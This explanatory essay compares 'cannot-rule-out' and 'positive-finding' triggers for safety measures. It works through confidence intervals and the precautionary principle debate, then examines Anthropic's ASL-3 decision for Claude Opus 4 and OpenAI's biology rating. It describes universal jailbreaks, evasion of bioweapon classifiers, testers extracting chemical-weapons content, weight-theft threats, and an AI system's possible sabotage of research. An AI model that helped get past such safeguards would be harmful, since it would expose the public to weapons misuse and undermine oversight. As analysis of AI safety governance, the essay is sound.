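# When inability to rule out a danger should itself trigger safeguards

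## What it means to act because a danger cannot be ruled out

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model, Claude Opus 4, because its staff could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make weapons capable of mass casualties. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to produce, notes that several companies released models with extra protections that year after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. It describes governments as facing an "evidence dilemma", in which officials who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

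Safety rules deal with this dilemma in one of two ways. A positive-finding trigger requires safeguards only once someone has shown that a danger is present. A cannot-rule-out trigger requires them unless someone shows that a specified danger is absent. Drug approval works in the second way, as does much of REACH, the European Union's chemicals law.

The two rules put the burden of proof on different parties. If the evidence is inconclusive, the people who want protection lose under a positive-finding trigger, and the maker of the product loses under a cannot-rule-out trigger. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011), the law professor Noah Sachs describes the choice in terms of statistical error. A legislature that makes the government prove harm is trying to avoid false positives, in which officials restrict something harmless, while one that makes the manufacturer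 prove safety is trying to avoid false negatives, in which something harmful goes on sale. Neither rule is neutral, because some default has to apply while the evidence is poor.

### The two triggers and the confidence interval

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can complete a certain laboratory-planning task in more than 20% of attempts. Testers run the task 40 times and the model succeeds 5 times, a rate of 12.5%. With so few attempts, the model's true rate could easily be higher or lower. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range of values consistent with the data. They calculate a 95% interval by a method that would capture the true value in at least 95% of repeated tests. For 5 successes in 40 attempts, the interval runs from about 4% to 27%.

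A positive-finding trigger requires safeguards when the whole interval lies above the 20% danger threshold, while a cannot-rule-out trigger requires them when any part of it does. The two rules disagree only when the interval straddles the threshold, as this one does. Such results fall in a zone of ambiguity, where the evidence does not show whether the model has crossed the threshold.

| Successes | Rate | 95% interval | Positive-finding trigger | Cannot-rule-out trigger |
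|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 40 | 12.5% | 4% to 27% | no safeguards | safeguards |
| 50 in 400 | 12.5% | 9% to 16% | no safeguards | no safeguards |
| 100 in 400 | 25% | 21% to 30% | safeguards | safeguards |

The first two rows have the same success rate and differ only in the amount of testing. Under a cannot-rule-out trigger, the extra testing means the developer does not have to apply the safeguards. With 40 attempts, any result from 3 to 13 successes (7.5% to 32.5%) is ambiguous. With 400, the ambiguous range narrows to roughly 16% to 24%.

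Too little testing therefore makes a positive-finding trigger likely to miss dangerous models and a cannot-rule-out trigger likely to impose needless safeguards on safe ones. Suppose a model's true success rate is 25%, which is above the threshold. In a test of 40 attempts, a positive-finding trigger would miss it about nine times in ten, because the testers would need to see at least 14 successes and would usually see about 10. A cannot-rule-out trigger would miss it about once in a thousand tests. But if the true rate were 12.5%, safely below the threshold, the same short test would lead a cannot-rule-out trigger to impose needless safeguards almost nine times in ten. With 400 attempts, this would happen about one time in fifty.

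Developers can make this calculation too. A firm that can operate freely until somebody proves harm gains little from looking for harm. Sachs uses legal scholar Wendy Wagner's phrase "strategic ignorance" to describe how American chemical makers avoided testing their own products. If safeguards apply by default, the firm has a commercial reason to pay for the 400 attempts. This is probably the best practical argument for the cannot-rule-out trigger, but it holds only where good evidence can release the firm from the safeguards.

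The confidence level serves as the standard of proof, or how strong the evidence must be before a question counts as settled. Moving from 95% to 99% widens every interval, so a positive-finding trigger requires safeguards less often and a cannot-rule-out trigger requires them more often. Drug regulators write some safety requirements as cannot-rule-out triggers, with a numerical margin that the upper end of the interval must stay below. However, the interval accounts only for chance in the sample. If the testers did a poor job of drawing out what the model can do, 400 attempts will give a narrow interval around the wrong number.

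### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Often the test turns up no bad events. The usual textbook formula then fails because it gives an interval of zero width around a rate of zero, as if a clean record proved perfect safety. Surgeons face the same difficulty with a new operation that has not yet killed anyone. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged them to use the rule of three, a shortcut from a 1983 paper by Hanley. If none of n patients has suffered the event, the upper 95% bound on its probability is about 3/n, provided that n is above 30.

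If the true probability of the event is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 2.996/n.

A hundred operations without a death cannot rule out a death rate as high as 3%. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out a rate above one in a million takes three million. The trials must also be independent. Testers learn far less from asking an AI model 3,000 slight rewordings of the same question than from asking it 3,000 different questions.

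This is a serious obstacle for rare dangers. If a rule required a developer to show by counting that the yearly chance of a catastrophe was below one in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 years without one. Nobody could meet that requirement, so the safeguards would be permanent however small the risk actually was. Cannot-rule-out triggers for rare catastrophes therefore have to rely on other evidence, such as evidence about how the harm would come about or about a more frequent event that would precede it. AI companies usually test whether a model can carry out a dangerous task. Testers can check this hundreds of times in a week, but they cannot measure how often actual attacks would occur.

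The rule of three can also be too pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that this pessimism compounds when analysts combine several probabilities. Suppose that a harm could arise in ten separate ways and that testers have run 300 clean trials of each. The rule bounds each rate at 1%, and the bounds add up to 10%. Yet if all ten rates really were 1%, the chance of seeing no events in all 3,000 trials would be less than one in a trillion. An analyst who adds up worst cases this way can keep almost any danger from being ruled out.

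### What the two mistakes cost

Intervals show where the triggers disagree. Which of them is right in the zone of ambiguity depends on the cost of being wrong in each direction. Let p be the probability of the harm if nobody takes precautions, L the loss if it happens, and C the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent the harm, they are worth having when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L.

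If safeguards cost $1 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss, they are worth the money once the probability of that loss exceeds 0.1%. Waiting until the harm was more likely than not would make sense only if the safeguards cost about half as much as the disaster. If the safeguards would prevent only half the loss, the probability needed to justify them doubles.

When a safeguard costs little and the possible loss is large, C/L is close to zero, and most inconclusive evidence cannot rule out a probability that low. The expected-loss rule therefore favours a cannot-rule-out trigger in such cases, because withholding protection sensibly would require good evidence that the danger is nearly absent.

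The case for safeguards is stronger when the harm is irreversible and the safeguards can be lifted. L is the whole loss if the harm cannot be stopped and repaired, but only the damage done before someone notices if it can. Safeguards can often be lifted. When they stay in place only until better tests arrive, C is the burden of a few months of caution, and the tests may show that the safeguards are no longer needed. The argument weakens if the safeguards prove hard to remove, or if delay itself does permanent damage.

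The same inequality also limits precaution. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) agrees that a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves very serious attention, but he sees no sense in a huge investment against a one-in-a-billion chance of anything short of a true catastrophe. He adds that people will often pay more than the expected loss to avoid a risk. Most would choose a certain loss of $20 over a 1% chance of losing $1,980, which is an average loss of $19.80, and a government that follows its citizens' preferences will also spend more than the expected loss on prevention.

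A harder problem is that using the formula requires a value for p, and in the zone of ambiguity nobody has a good one. In 2001 American officials were deciding whether to lower the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year. By Sunstein's account it might save as many as 112 lives annually or as few as 5, so the cost per life saved was between about $1.8 million and $40 million. A regulator who uses the high estimate of arsenic's harm will approve the stricter limit, while one who uses the low estimate may well refuse. If officials are cautious about arsenic but use a best guess for everything the rule might disrupt, their choice of which uncertainty to be cautious about decides the outcome.

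### The five parts of a rule

To apply the rule "protect unless the danger can be ruled out," somebody has to specify the danger, what must be shown to rule it out, who decides whether that has been shown, the default safeguard, and when the safeguard ends. Medical licensing, one of Sachs's examples, has all five.

In medical licensing, the danger is that untrained people will perform surgery and prescribe drugs. The danger has to be specific because nobody could show that a doctor will never do any harm. The required showing is what the applicant must demonstrate, here skills, training and knowledge, and the standard of proof. It should be possible to meet. The state licensing authority decides whether the applicant has met the burden. Sachs remarks that writers on precaution have rarely said who should make this decision. That is a large omission, because a firm that judges its own evidence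 can escape the burden the rule puts on it.

The default safeguard in medicine is a complete ban on practice without a licence. Other rules use milder defaults, such as warning labels, limits on use or protective equipment for workers. A milder default lowers C, which makes it easier to justify acting on weak evidence. The exit is the evidence or procedure that lifts the safeguard, and a rule with no workable exit is a ban, even if it is called something else. In medicine, the exit is the grant of the licence.

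Lawyers further divide the applicant's task into a burden of production, which is the duty to do the research and hand it over, and a burden of persuasion, which is the duty to convince the judge. A legislature can impose only the burden of production, in which case the public gets the data but the regulator must still use the data to prove harm.

### The precautionary principle

Most of the debate over such rules has been about the precautionary principle, a name that covers at least two different ideas. The weak form appears in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which 172 countries adopted by consensus. Under it, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This removes one excuse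 for inaction but does not shift the burden of proof. A government could comply and still require a positive finding of danger before acting, as long as it did not insist on certainty.

The burden-shifting form comes from a meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and officials in January 1998 at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network, one of the conveners, published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The statement calls for precautionary measures when an activity raises threats of harm, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and says the activity's proponent, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". It omits the word "serious" and the condition that measures be cost-effective. The participants also wanted the principle to cover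 "all human endeavors".

Many variants fall between these two or go beyond them. Sunstein reports that Richard Stewart, another legal scholar, sorts them into four types. One is merely that uncertainty should not preclude regulation. Another requires a margin of safety below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. The remaining two put the burden of proof on the people in favour of the activity. Unless they can show that it presents "no appreciable risk", one version requires the best available technology and the other prohibits the activity. Both therefore apply when a danger cannot be ruled out, and they set a very demanding standard for ruling it out.

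Sunstein accepts the weak form. He calls it a truism but sees some use in it, because nearly a fifth of Americans in one survey opposed any costly step against global warming until its seriousness was certain. He objects to the strong form, which he takes to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the economic costs are high. He complains that "it leads in no direction at all".

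Under the strong form, a possible harm that nobody has ruled out is enough to forbid an activity. But regulation is also an activity with possible harms. A ban on nuclear power may lead to more burning of coal. Slow approval of medicines keeps good drugs from patients along with bad ones. Strict arsenic limits could drive households to private wells with worse water. Nobody can rule these harms out either, so the principle forbids the activity, the regulation, and inaction. In terms of intervals, the interval for the safeguard's harm straddles its own threshold. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, trust nature more than technology, and attend to whichever danger comes easily to mind. The principle then seems to give guidance because they are looking at only one of the risks.

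Sachs replies that Sunstein has attacked a version of the precautionary principle that hardly anyone wants to enact. In Sachs's version, regulation should apply presumptively where an activity poses serious threats, even under scientific uncertainty. The proponent may rebut the presumption by showing that the risk is acceptable, and does not have to prove that it is zero. "Precautionary triggers" limit the presumption to cases with some initial sign of serious hazard, such as laboratory evidence that a chemical can cause cancer. "Regulatory offramps", which are exits in the sense used here, let a manufacturer keep selling by showing that the actual risk is not substantial, that exposure limits can control it, or that the benefits outweigh it.

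He also points out that legislators regularly choose between risks and still manage to act. Medical licensing reduces the supply of doctors in the United States, where, according to federal figures he cites, 65 million people live in areas short of health professionals. Some of them presumably suffer as a result, but all fifty states require a licence. A rule can also address a known risk that it would create. When negotiators drew up a global ban on the insecticide DDT, they let countries register to keep using it against the mosquitoes that spread malaria.

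This reply to the charge of paralysis succeeds. The contradiction arises only if the presumption covers every risk of every course of action, including the risks of the safeguard. A rule that names one danger, one default and one way to overturn that default does not contradict itself, any more than a driving test does. But Sachs's triggers require some positive evidence of hazard before the burden shifts, so his scheme becomes a cannot-rule-out rule only after a modest positive finding. He also concedes that the principle should not govern all risks. It has no use against natural disasters, which have no proponent, and he would not apply it where lawsuits, insurance or informed consent already handle the risk.

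Sunstein's deeper point still holds, because the strong principle doesn't specify which danger should get the presumption, or how large the burdens of the default may grow before the presumption should be reversed. Sachs leaves both questions to legislators, who will have to examine the risks on both sides, as Sunstein asked. Sachs also defends a ban on certain plastic softeners in toys by arguing that a documented risk need not carry the same weight as a speculative risk from whatever replaces them. That is fair for those softeners, because scientists had documented their hazards. But the strong principle is meant for cases in which the target risk is itself uncertain. In those cases Sachs's argument works against him, because a defender of precaution cannot dismiss the safeguard's risks merely because they are speculative too.

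Sachs relies heavily on the long record of licensing laws, which shows that such rules can operate for decades. It does not show that they do more good than harm, because the losses from a needless safeguard are hard to see. Allowing a safeguard to be lifted on evidence of safety only partly solves this problem, because it mainly helps those who can produce the evidence. A manufacturer can pay for trials and apply for approval, but a patient who would have done well on a drug that never reached the market cannot apply for anything. Nobody in the procedure is likely to raise that patient's loss unless the judge is instructed to count it.

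## Anthropic and Claude Opus 4, May 2025

A company can adopt a cannot-rule-out trigger without being legally required to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic first issued it in September 2023. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, about a week before the company launched Claude Opus 4.

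The policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Every earlier Anthropic model ran under ASL-2, which includes training the model to refuse harmful requests and enough security to stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 adds stronger barriers to misuse and to theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model outside the company's control.

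A model needs ASL-3 once it reaches a capability threshold. It crosses the threshold relevant to Opus 4 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic compares this with what the same people could manage using the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. Because the baseline stays in 2023, a model can cross the threshold even if rival models already offer the same help. However, Anthropic reserved the option to lower its own safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection, on the ground that its model would then add little to the total risk.

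### The required showing

Until October 2024, Anthropic relied on tests it had specified in advance. It then began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough below the threshold, explaining that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be stricter than the threshold warranted. In effect, this moved the burden of proof onto the staff who wanted to keep the lighter safeguards.

Under version 2.2, a model needs a full assessment if it is notably more capable than the last model fully assessed, or if six months of improvements in technique have accumulated. Anthropic must then show that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold without a surprising advance in widely available methods for improving finished models. This demonstration has four parts.

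Threat model mapping means working out who might misuse the model, by what route, and at which steps its help would matter. Anthropic must make a compelling case that it has covered the most likely and most harmful routes, and that no untested route carries substantial risk. The tests, called evaluations, must provide strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. Staff must also explain the results and check that low scores aren't caused by badly designed tests.

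Elicitation means trying to get the model to perform as well as it can. The showing fails if researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker can get sufficiently useful results. An attacker might talk the model out of its refusals or steal its weights, so the researchers test versions without refusal training and allow for expert prompting, extra software tools and further training. For forecasting, staff informally estimate how far new training and better elicitation will raise the scores in the months before the next round of tests.

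None of the four parts has a numerical standard of proof. The case must be "compelling" and the evidence "strong", which in practice means strong enough to satisfy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member whose job is to see that the policy works. They read a written report on the model's capabilities and make the final determination, so Anthropic both makes the case and judges it. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults, receive the decision before a release, but the policy does not require their approval.

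If the company cannot show this, it acts as though the model had crossed the threshold. It applies ASL-3 and checks that the model does not also need ASL-4, the level for models that could substantially help a state weapons programme. If the ASL-3 measures are not ready, Anthropic can use interim ones that give the same assurance. Failing that, it must withdraw the model or, where the weakness is in security, delete the weights. In a footnote, Anthropic says it expects "a substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to the threshold but staff cannot rule out the risk, and it chose in advance to treat that uncertainty as a reason for safeguards.

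### The evidence on Opus 4

In the system card for Opus 4, a technical document that accompanied the model, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. It gave priority to rule-out tests, in which a poor score gives staff confidence that a model is below the threshold. Rule-in tests are meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold, and are much harder to run because they usually need human participants.

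Anthropic concentrated on biology, especially pandemics. It ran no chemical tests of its own and drew on analysis by British and American government institutes. For nuclear and radiological risks, it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, and Anthropic does not publish those results.

The most direct evidence came from a trial of uplift, which is how much the model improves people's performance. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI developers, lists this trial for Anthropic and none for the other six.

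People without the model scored 25% on average, plus or minus 13 points. Those with Opus 4 scored 63%, plus or minus 13, and those with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic also assessed, scored 42%, plus or minus 11. Anthropic calculates uplift by dividing the score with a model by the score without one, which gives 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. It had judged beforehand that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below the 2.8 threshold, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out the need for ASL-3.

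The arithmetic supports that decision. If the plus-or-minus figures are standard deviations in groups of nine, the 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio is roughly 1.8 to 3.6, which includes 2.8. If they are 95% margins, the interval is wider, at about 1.4 to 4.4. Under the first assumption, each group would have needed nearly 120 people, with the same scores, to bring the top of the interval below 2.8.

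The benchmark of 5 times had a different fault, which was that no result could reach it. The control group scored 25% and nobody can score above 100%, so the ratio could not exceed 4. The blog post *Claude 4 You: Safety and Alignment* raises this objection and quotes a reply from Anthropic's side conceding that the metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out". Anthropic's alternative benchmark was a raw uplift of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was out of reach as well, because only 75 were available. In that case, the trial could not have produced a positive finding however dangerous the model was. This mistake could have kept the safeguards off if they had required a positive finding, but under Anthropic's rule it only removed one way of settling the question.

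The model improved participants' plans considerably, but every plan still contained errors that the graders classed as critical failures.

Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience separately questioned the models over three days. They had no numerical benchmark and instead wrote a report on whether release without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully raise the risk. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon, but they also found critical errors that would have stopped many actors from succeeding.

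The remaining tests pointed in several directions.

| Test | Anthropic's benchmark | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, ratio of scores | 2.8 or less acceptable, 5 or more significant risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1, score over five attempts | below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2, score over five attempts | below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
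| Weapons knowledge, questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

Opus 4 passed the rule-in threshold on one of the virology tasks, but on the knowledge questions it scored slightly below the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had scored 18. Anthropic distrusted the knowledge test because human graders scored it inconsistently. On a set of virology questions with images, the threshold was the experts' average of 22.1%, which Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten, so the test could no longer rule anything out. No model completed a task that involved evading DNA suppliers' order checks.

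Anthropic was less strict with Sonnet 4, which it released under ASL-2. Both of Sonnet 4's virology scores fell between 50% and 80%, where Anthropic's scheme calls for additional evaluation. The system card says only that the model remained below the rule-in line, which is the wrong line for a cannot-rule-out trigger. The planning trial also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable. If the plus-or-minus figures are 95% margins, the top of that version's interval was about 3.0. Anthropic had other grounds for its decision, since Deloitte's experts found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly below Opus 4, and the company planned more testing. Still, a middling score should not count in favor of a firm that bears the burden of proof.

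### Why the company said neither yes nor no

The trial did not establish that Opus 4 could significantly help novices, since every plan had critical failures and the uplift was below 2.8. But staff could not show that the model lacked this ability. *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, by Billy Perrigo in *TIME*, quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist: "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky." Kaplan said it was close enough that the company could not rule the risk out.

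The rule let Anthropic release Opus 4 with stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that models near a threshold take longer to assess, and that the company was still studying the question. If the rule had first required a finding that the model needed the safeguards, users would have had Opus 4 with weaker protection during that study, unless Anthropic delayed the release.

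Anthropic had largely prepared for this outcome, however. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, which had shown some improvement on weapons-related tasks, the company decided to put stronger safeguards on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established a need for them. It wanted to have the safeguards ready before they became necessary and to start learning from their use. They were in place by launch day, so Anthropic could admit uncertainty without delaying the product. Kaplan told Perrigo that Anthropic did not want to affect customers, and Claude was then bringing in more than $2 billion a year. In terms of the expected-loss rule, preparation had made C small. That is a good reason to prepare, but it is unclear whether the company would have admitted the same uncertainty if doing so had cost it months of sales.

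The decision also depended heavily on judgment. Anson Ho and Arden Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, asked how exactly Anthropic had reached its conclusion. The published benchmarks do not answer this, because Opus 4 was on the safe side of one and the dangerous side of another. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says he takes such thresholds seriously but not literally. He expects a leading developer to treat an obviously risky model as if it had crossed a threshold, and to amend the threshold when a crossing looks harmless. The handling of Opus 4 fits the first expectation. Mowshowitz would rather see companies honour the thresholds even when they think a case should not count, since people in a hurry to release a product will find reasons not to count it.

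Anthropic could return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if it met the same requirement, showing through further study that the model was safely below the threshold. The policy set no deadline for that study. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how staff retrained the biology filter on that 2026 model to block far fewer harmless requests. Anthropic also rewrote the underlying rule in 2026.

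### What the trigger switched on

The main new barrier was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful content. To build them, Anthropic wrote descriptions of prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that might be legitimate but relate to the same threats. It then generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers on them.

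The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that reliably get past a model's defences on many questions. Anthropic's experts had advised that building a weapon with AI would take repeated help over a long period, so a trick that works once is much less useful to an attacker than one that keeps working. For the same reason, Anthropic did not design the classifiers to stop people from looking up single facts that are already easy to find.

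Anthropic supports the classifiers with slower monitoring systems that search past conversations for attacks that got through, and with a bounty programme that pays outsiders to report jailbreaks. By the launch, the programme had found one universal jailbreak, which Anthropic fixed. Perrigo reports that the finder received $25,000. When staff learn of a new attack, they generate many variations on it and retrain the classifiers, aiming to block it within days or weeks. Scientists with legitimate reasons to discuss dangerous biology can get exemptions from some of the blocking if Anthropic has vetted their organisation.

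Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Staff who need the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires automatically. Anthropic also limited outgoing data. Because the weights are large, these limits would slow a thief copying them, who would then be more likely to be noticed before finishing. Anthropic described the limits as preliminary. Under its policy, the company expected 5% to 10% of employees to work on security, and it reported 5.2%.

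The new safeguards covered only part of the danger that had triggered them. The threshold includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the classifiers initially covered only biological ones, which Anthropic believed accounted for the vast majority of the risk. When outside testers got chemical-weapons material past the model's defences, the company's reply, quoted in *Claude 4 You: Safety and Alignment*, was that chemical attacks were outside the scope of its strongest protections. Kaplan told Perrigo that even within biology, the company was not trying to block every weapon that could kill people without causing a pandemic.

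A narrow filter is defensible because a broad one would get in the way of many more chemists and biologists. But Anthropic had neither run its own tests for chemical weapons nor applied its strongest filter to them. If it was treating the model as if it had crossed the whole threshold, it should have done more about chemical weapons.

### Changing the promises before the test

Critics pointed out that Anthropic had written the rule, judged its own compliance and could change the terms. Perrigo noted that breaking the policy carried no external penalty beyond possible damage to the company's reputation. On launch day, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had dropped a 2023 promise to define ASL-4, including the tests that would warn of its approach, by the time the company reached ASL-3. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated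 and said that changes go through a defined process with board approval. Anthropic also pointed out that the current policy contains capability thresholds for ASL-4. However, that policy has no warning tests and leaves the ASL-4 safeguards for a future update. Anthropic had recorded its decision to drop the 2023 promise in its March 2025 changelog, where it promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

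The security change came closer to the launch. ASL-3 is meant to protect the weights from criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, though not from states that specifically target Anthropic. Before 14 May 2025, the only insiders explicitly outside its scope were highly sophisticated ones whom a state had compromised. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all those compromised by a state.

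The word "sophisticated" is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access. A sophisticated insider has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, while a basic insider cannot get into them. An engineer whose job involves the weights therefore counts as sophisticated even without special skill in espionage. The revised standard no longer requires protection against the employees best placed to steal the weights.

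Anthropic explains in the changelog that the biological threat comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. It adds that few employees could steal the weights, so these employees do not significantly affect the overall risk. The other threshold that required ASL-3 security concerned models able to automate AI research. For those models, the company's main worry was sabotage by the AI system itself, which does not require theft.

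The explanation is partly convincing. A jailbreak posted online can spread in an afternoon, while few people could run stolen weights of that size. The small number of possible thieves makes theft less likely, but it doesn't reduce the harm a theft could do. One thief could give many people access by selling or publishing the copy. Anthropic warned that stolen weights would let attackers escape its monitoring and get the persistent, unrestricted access that its biological scenarios involve.

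The practical effect was probably smaller than the change on paper, because the two-person approval rule applies to these same employees. The timing still matters for the trigger, however. Anthropic's argument about insiders may be sound, but the company made it days before it had to meet the standard, and the changelog explains the new scope but not the timing. Anthropic still met its obligation to apply ASL-3, though ASL-3 now required less.

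### Eleven months without the classifiers

A more serious problem came to light in August 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that the company's biological classifiers had never run on one large body of traffic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), this traffic came from contractors whom Anthropic pays to converse with its models and rate the answers. The classifiers did not run on the contractors' platforms from May 2025, when Anthropic first used the classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations.

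The cause was a software setting, intended for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the logging. Without logs, the monitoring that should have caught a failed classifier had no data.

The ASL-3 standard allows the company to give trusted users a less protected model if other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, provide equivalent assurance. Anthropic had no equivalent controls for the contractors. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic said many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker. The company concluded that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got hired, for instance to do red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave).

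Anthropic then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people had typed during the period for signs of misuse. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations touched on knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short.

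That conclusion is plausible, and the point about short conversations agrees with the experts' earlier advice that a weapon would take sustained help. But the average contractor had more than 2,600 exchanges, and someone could spread a long project over many short conversations. The check on red-teamers was also thin, because staff read only 30 of their 378 conversations, which needed the closest reading if an attacker could have entered through a red-teaming job. By the rule of three, a clean sample of that size is consistent with about 35 concerning conversations among the 378. The review also could not have found anything that Sonnet 5 had failed to flag.

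Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, did not cover the contractor platforms. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the correction as a quiet retroactive downgrade. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

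Anthropic had already found one on the same platforms in April 2026, when an outside tip led it to contractors who had obtained an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the contractors could access Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it.

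The trigger worked in May 2025, when Anthropic admitted that it could not rule out the danger and ordered the safeguard. But for the next eleven months, nobody established whether the safeguard was running everywhere it should have been. The policy provided for an outside review about once a year, but that review covered only whether the company had followed its procedures. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an external review of the risk reports, but it had not done so by August 2026.

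## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: precautionary ratings from 2025 to 2026

Two months after Anthropic released Opus 4, OpenAI also put stronger safeguards on a product without having established that the product needed them, though its written policy gave it more room than Anthropic's to decide against them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. It aims to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

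### High and Critical capability

The framework has two capability thresholds in each area. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing danger. In biology, that means helping novices create a known biological or chemical threat meaningfully more than the tools of 2021 could. A model reaches Critical when it creates a new kind of danger, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat.

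In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

A model with High capability requires safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it and security controls while OpenAI develops it. A model with Critical capability requires safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it, because a model that can break into well-defended systems is dangerous inside the company too. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

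To rate a model, staff first run automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that the model may have crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

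This scheme favors caution but does not clearly assign the burden of proof. Anthropic's policy required staff to show that a model was below a threshold, whereas OpenAI's calls for "holistic judgment" about whether the model has crossed one. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, and it requires extra protection during development for any model it forecasts will reach Critical. But neither provision settles what to do with a finished model when nobody can tell whether it has reached High.

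### The biology rating becomes a default

In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a system that could research a topic over many steps, operate a web browser and run code. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* said the company would treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry and activate the associated safeguards. It described the decision as precautionary and said OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

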